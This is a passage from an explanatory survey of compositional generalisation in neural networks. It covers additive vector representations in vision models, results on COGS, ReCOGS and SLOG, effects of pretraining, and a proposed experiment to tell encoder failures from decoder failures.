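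The variation that the sums did not capture was spread over many dimensions, with none dominant. Uselis and colleagues conclude that this remaining variation has no particular structure. But it would be spread out in the same way if each combination also had its own arbitrary component, so the finding does not rule out such components.

The test for orthogonality used the absolute cosine similarity between parts. For parts of different concepts, this averaged between 0.09 and 0.12 in the pretrained models, against 0.32 in the untrained network. For parts of the same concept, it averaged about 0.54. The low similarity across concepts fits the theory, but unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. In 768 dimensions, the average for two random directions is about 0.03, so the models' parts overlap more than chance would predict. The better evidence is that parts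 of different concepts overlap less in the pretrained models than in the untrained network.

The contrast between same and different concepts was weaker on ImageNet-AO, a more natural set of pictures. Each picture is labelled with an adjective and a noun, and many of the pairs are unusual. In one CLIP model, the similarity was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective. An untrained network averaged 0.49 both within and across concepts.

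Uselis and colleagues also trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three image datasets, models with more additive representations (a higher R²) tended to be more accurate. This held when the probes were trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations. The same pattern appeared on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO when CLIP-style models used text vectors as classifiers instead of trained probes. These two datasets are useful because their unusual combinations probably did not occur in the models' original training.

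The trend flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum, especially on dSprites and MPI3D, so models that are additive to different degrees can be almost equally accurate on new combinations. This is also possible in the worked example, because the green square could move some distance from its additive position before any classifier made a mistake.

The correlation does not establish that additive vectors cause the higher accuracy. The models differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both additivity and accuracy. For instance, a model that recognises shapes poorly will have vectors that vary for reasons unrelated to shape, which can lower its R² and also cause errors on familiar combinations. The survey compares accuracy on new combinations, not the drop in accuracy from familiar to new ones, so it cannot distinguish poor recognition from poor generalisation.

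The evidence from the networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch in 2025 has a similar problem. Training on more combinations could have raised both additivity and accuracy on new combinations, without either causing the other. Testing whether additivity improves accuracy would require changing how additive one model's vectors are while keeping its training combinations and its accuracy on familiar inputs the same.

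## Why networks with compositional vectors still fail on new combinations

Pretrained vision models with more additive vectors tend to be more accurate on new combinations. In language, however, the evidence is mixed. McCoy and colleagues found compositional vectors in almost every network they examined, but they note that many earlier studies found that networks handle new combinations poorly. This is puzzling, because a network that builds its vectors from fillers and roles should be able to handle a familiar filler in a new role.

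The two sets of findings concern different combinations, which partly explains why they differ. McCoy and colleagues withheld filler-role pairs only when fitting their formula, whereas the reported failures involve pairs that were missing from the network's training.

### COGS

The example that McCoy and colleagues give comes from Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, who trained networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled", for instance, becomes

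cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which means that there is a cat, x₁, and that it is the agent of a smiling event, x₂. The subscripts are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero. In the 24,155 training examples, "hedgehog" occurs once, as a subject. The test includes 1,000 sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". There are 21 kinds of test like this, and an answer counts only if the whole formula is exactly right.

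The networks got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right but only 16–35% of the new combinations. Kim and Linzen then repeated the experiment with 100 training examples of each such word instead of one. The table gives some results for a transformer and a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions.

| What is new in the test | Transformer, 1 example | Transformer, 100 | LSTM, 1 example | LSTM, 100 |
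|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun trained as subject, now object | 31% | 86% | 5% | 93% |
| noun trained as object, now subject | 87% | 86% | 28% | 98% |
| name trained as subject, now object | 30% | 54% | 0% | 60% |
| noun trained only in isolation, now object | 6% | 82% | 5% | 5% |
| phrase like "on the table" modifying a subject | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| clauses nested more deeply than in training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

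In the first row, "hedgehog" never occurs as an object in training, but adding 99 more sentences with "hedgehog" as a subject fixed most of the errors. The lack of examples with "hedgehog" as an object was therefore not the main cause of the errors.

The last two rows differ from the others because the sentence structure itself is new. In training, phrases like "on the table" modify only grammatical objects, and none of the networks could interpret "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase modifies the subject. Training on more examples of individual words does not address this problem.

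The accuracy gap between new word positions and new structures persisted when researchers improved the training. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) report in *ReCOGS* that a later study raised a transformer's overall accuracy from 35% to 81% by changing how the model encodes positions and how long it trains. The improved model reached 95% on familiar words in new positions but still scored zero on new structures.

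### Later models and the effect of pretraining

Eighteen of the 21 kinds of test in COGS put words into familiar structures, and the other three require new structures. A model that got everything right on the eighteen and nothing right on the three would score 18/21, or about 86%. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 81% and 82% after further training on COGS, and 84% and 83% when they were also trained with reinforcement learning. These totals are consistent with the models still failing on new structures, but don't prove it. Both models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026.

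A successor called SLOG adds 17 kinds of test with new structures. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) describes it as the standard test of this ability. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) lists results from 2023, in which two pretrained language models, T5 and a LLaMA model, each got about 40% right and a transformer without pretraining got 27%. On sentences with a phrase modifying the subject, T5 scored 1% and LLaMA 29%.

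Pretraining makes such tests harder to interpret. COGS controls which positions "hedgehog" occurs in, but a language model's pretraining text contains the word in every position. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) therefore replaced the controlled words in COGS with invented strings such as "bahufowu" or with tokens added to T5's vocabulary. It also tested the same words in the positions they had in training. The table leaves out the tests with new structures.

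| Form of the controlled words | Familiar positions | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| real English words | 97% | 96% |
| invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| new tokens with random initial vectors | 79% | 37% |
| new tokens that start near the average of existing vectors | 38% | 7% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. For the invented strings, however, accuracy was just as low in familiar positions, so the drop seems to come from the strings rather than the new combinations. The new tokens give better evidence of a failure to generalise, because accuracy fell much further in new positions than in familiar ones. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) also found that replacing the words sharply reduced accuracy in pretrained models but not in models without pretraining.

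Pretraining can even lower accuracy on new combinations when they involve new tokens. A smaller version of T5 got 87% of the new combinations right when it trained on COGS alone, 92% after a moderate amount of pretraining, and 33% after full pretraining. Perhaps the pretrained layers process a noun correctly only if its vector lies in a certain region, and training on a single example doesn't move the new token's vector there. This would fit Patel and colleagues' finding on SCAN that a network with frozen layers could use "jump" correctly once its vector was in the right place.

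### Structure only where there was training

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks might develop compositional vectors only for the combinations in their training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, which stores one vector per word in a table. Suppose the vectors satisfy king − man + woman = queen. The table can hold any vector for any word, so this pattern must come from training. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, the other vectors would still have their compositional structure, but training would not have moved the vector for "queen" to fit it.

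McCoy and colleagues say this is possible in principle, but leave open whether it applies to networks that do more than look up vectors in a table. Each table entry belongs to one word, whereas an encoder uses the same weights for every input, so training it on some combinations also affects the vectors of others.

Whether those vectors end up in the right place depends on the encoder. Take the earlier grid of coloured shapes, in which the red triangle is missing from training. Let the input be a list with a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. A linear layer, h = Wx + b, gives a red triangle the vector

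h = W_red + W_triangle + b,

where W_red and W_triangle are columns of W. The network uses both columns for other objects during training, so the new vector lies exactly where the parallelogram rule predicts. The problem with "queen" does not arise.

The encoder could also have a unit that computes σ(x_red + x_triangle − 1), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. This unit outputs 1 for a red triangle and 0 for the other eight objects. Training includes no red triangles, so the unit always outputs 0, and gradient descent never changes it or the weights that connect it to the next layer. When a red triangle appears after training, the unit's effect on the next layer depends only on the random initial values of those weights, as with the untrained entry for "queen". An encoder that computes its vectors can therefore still behave partly like a table. Kernel theory explains in the same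 way why answers to new combinations can be wrong.

On COGS, training on more sentences with "hedgehog" as a subject helped networks handle "hedgehog" as an object. This should not have happened if networks developed structure only for the pairs in training, so it counts against the strongest version of the explanation. But language networks do contain an actual table, which holds the initial vector of each word. A vector trained on one sentence may work in that sentence without resembling the vectors of other nouns. The network may therefore have a general way of binding nouns to the object role but lack a suitable vector for "hedgehog". Kim and Linzen did not examine the vectors, so this is a conjecture.

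The explanation is more plausible for new structures, although it then depends on what counts as a new combination. Wei trained a small network on top of a frozen language model to identify the grammatical type of each word. The network was right on every test sentence where a prepositional phrase modified an indirect object and wrong on every one where it modified the subject. In the training data, modifiers always come after the verb, as indirect objects do, while subjects come before it. A modified indirect object may therefore not have been a new combination for this network.

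Average scores can hide such patterns. Wei's network scored 41.4% on questions containing modified nouns. When Wei divided the 1,000 sentences into ten finer grammatical patterns, the network was right on all 414 sentences in six patterns and wrong on all 586 in the other four.

### Encoder, later layers or decoder

A network can also fail on a new combination when its vectors contain the information it needs. The combination's vector may be linearly decodable but not where the additive rule would put it. This probably happened in Uselis and colleagues' image classifiers, because at medium coverage their output layers often misclassified new combinations that a probe could decode.

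A network may also fail because its later layers lose the parts that its early layers represent correctly. Redhardt and colleagues observed this in networks that received an explicit list of a task's modules and still failed on new tasks.

Finally, the decoder may fail even when it receives a suitable vector, and the previous section showed that this can happen even with exactly additive vectors. In COGS, the evidence for a decoder problem comes from changes to the formulas. The original notation writes each variable as "x", an underscore and a number. In the formula for "A cat rolled Lina", "Lina" has to follow a comma, where the network usually has to produce an "x". Wu and colleagues removed the "x" and the underscore. This kept the meaning the same and made the tokens after a comma more evenly distributed.

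When Wu and colleagues changed the notation of the formulas, a transformer's accuracy on sentences with a name as an object rose from 74% to 92% for names that had occurred only as subjects in training, and from 62% to 81% for names that had occurred only in isolation. The sentences were the same, so much of the difficulty must have come from producing formulas in the original notation. This does not prove that the original encoder was sound, because they trained each network from scratch and the new formulas could also have changed the encoder. LSTMs stayed at 5% on the names that had been subjects, so their problem was probably different.

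New structures also require the decoder to produce outputs unlike those it saw in training. The longest formula in Kim and Linzen's COGS training set has 153 tokens, while the longest correct answer in the test has 480. In 90% of the errors on deeply nested sentences, the network ended its formula too early. Wu and colleagues point out that the new structures also put familiar variable names in unfamiliar contexts. Rewriting the formulas without changing their meaning, and joining training examples into longer ones, allowed even basic networks to succeed on some of these tests. A revised version of COGS that accounts for these problems was still very difficult for them.

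In the reinforcement learning study, training by reward mainly made a model's first answer more accurate across several tests of compositional generalisation. When the models could give many answers, those trained only on correct examples were about as likely as the reward-trained models to include the right one. The wrong answers from models trained only on correct examples often repeated structures that were common in training. Such a model can produce the correct answer but is more likely to give a familiar one, which suggests that its failures are not always due to missing information.

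### Separated factors are not enough

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) found that networks generalised only weakly to new combinations of concept values, however well their vectors separated the concepts. Many researchers had hoped that disentangled representations, in which each number or small group of numbers in the vector varies with only one concept, would solve the problem. The paper tested autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then use a decoder to rebuild the image from it. Some combinations were left out of training, and the networks were then tested on rebuilding images of them. Generalisation was also weak when the decoder received perfectly separated vectors directly, so the decoder can be at fault.

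*Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by Montero and colleagues, found that when a network failed on new combinations, its encoder had also put them in the wrong region of the vector space. The networks succeeded only if training left out few combinations or if the concepts affected separate parts of the image. So vectors that separate the concepts on familiar images may not do so on new ones, as McCoy and colleagues' explanation predicts.

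Wiedemer and colleagues' single drawing network received a true description of each shape and still failed on new combinations. This also suggests that separating the inputs helps little if later layers can combine them in an arbitrary way.

### An experiment to locate the failure

The autoencoder studies come close to locating the failure, but they did not fit a role-filler equation. To apply the idea to language or lists, a researcher would have to withhold a combination from the network itself. With a network that copies lists, for example, the experiment could go as follows:

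1. Train the network on lists in which C is common but never comes third. Train a second network on all lists for comparison.
2. Fit a TPR to the first network's vectors for familiar lists. Leave some familiar pairs out of the fitting to check that the formula can predict pairs it was not fitted to.
3. Calculate the vector for a list with C in third place, and compare it with the vector that the encoder produces. The formula's usual error on familiar lists shows how close the two should be.
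4. Give the decoder both vectors, one at a time, and check which of them leads to the correct list.

| Is the encoder's vector close to the prediction? | Does the decoder answer correctly from the predicted vector? | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | encoder |
| yes | no | decoder |
| no | no | both, or the formula does not apply to new pairs |
| yes | yes | none, unless the decoder is sensitive to the small remaining difference |

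If networks develop compositional vectors only for familiar combinations, the encoder's vector for a new combination should be far from the additive prediction. It should also be far from the prediction if it contains the right information in a form that is not additive. A probe trained on lists with and without C in third place could distinguish these cases, because it would succeed only if the vector contained that information. Comparing the vector with the prediction at every layer would show whether early layers place the new combination correctly and later ones move it.

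The second network is a control. It was trained on lists with C in third place, so its decoder should handle them correctly. If its decoder also failed on vectors calculated from a TPR fitted without those lists, the cause would be the fitting, not how the first network generalises.

On COGS, one could also vary how often "hedgehog" occurs as a subject in the training data. If the encoder caused the errors after a single example, its vectors for sentences with "hedgehog" as an object should move towards the predicted positions as accuracy rises. If they are already there after one example, the improvement must come from the decoder. A transformer produces a vector for every token, so the comparison would have to cover all the vectors the decoder uses.
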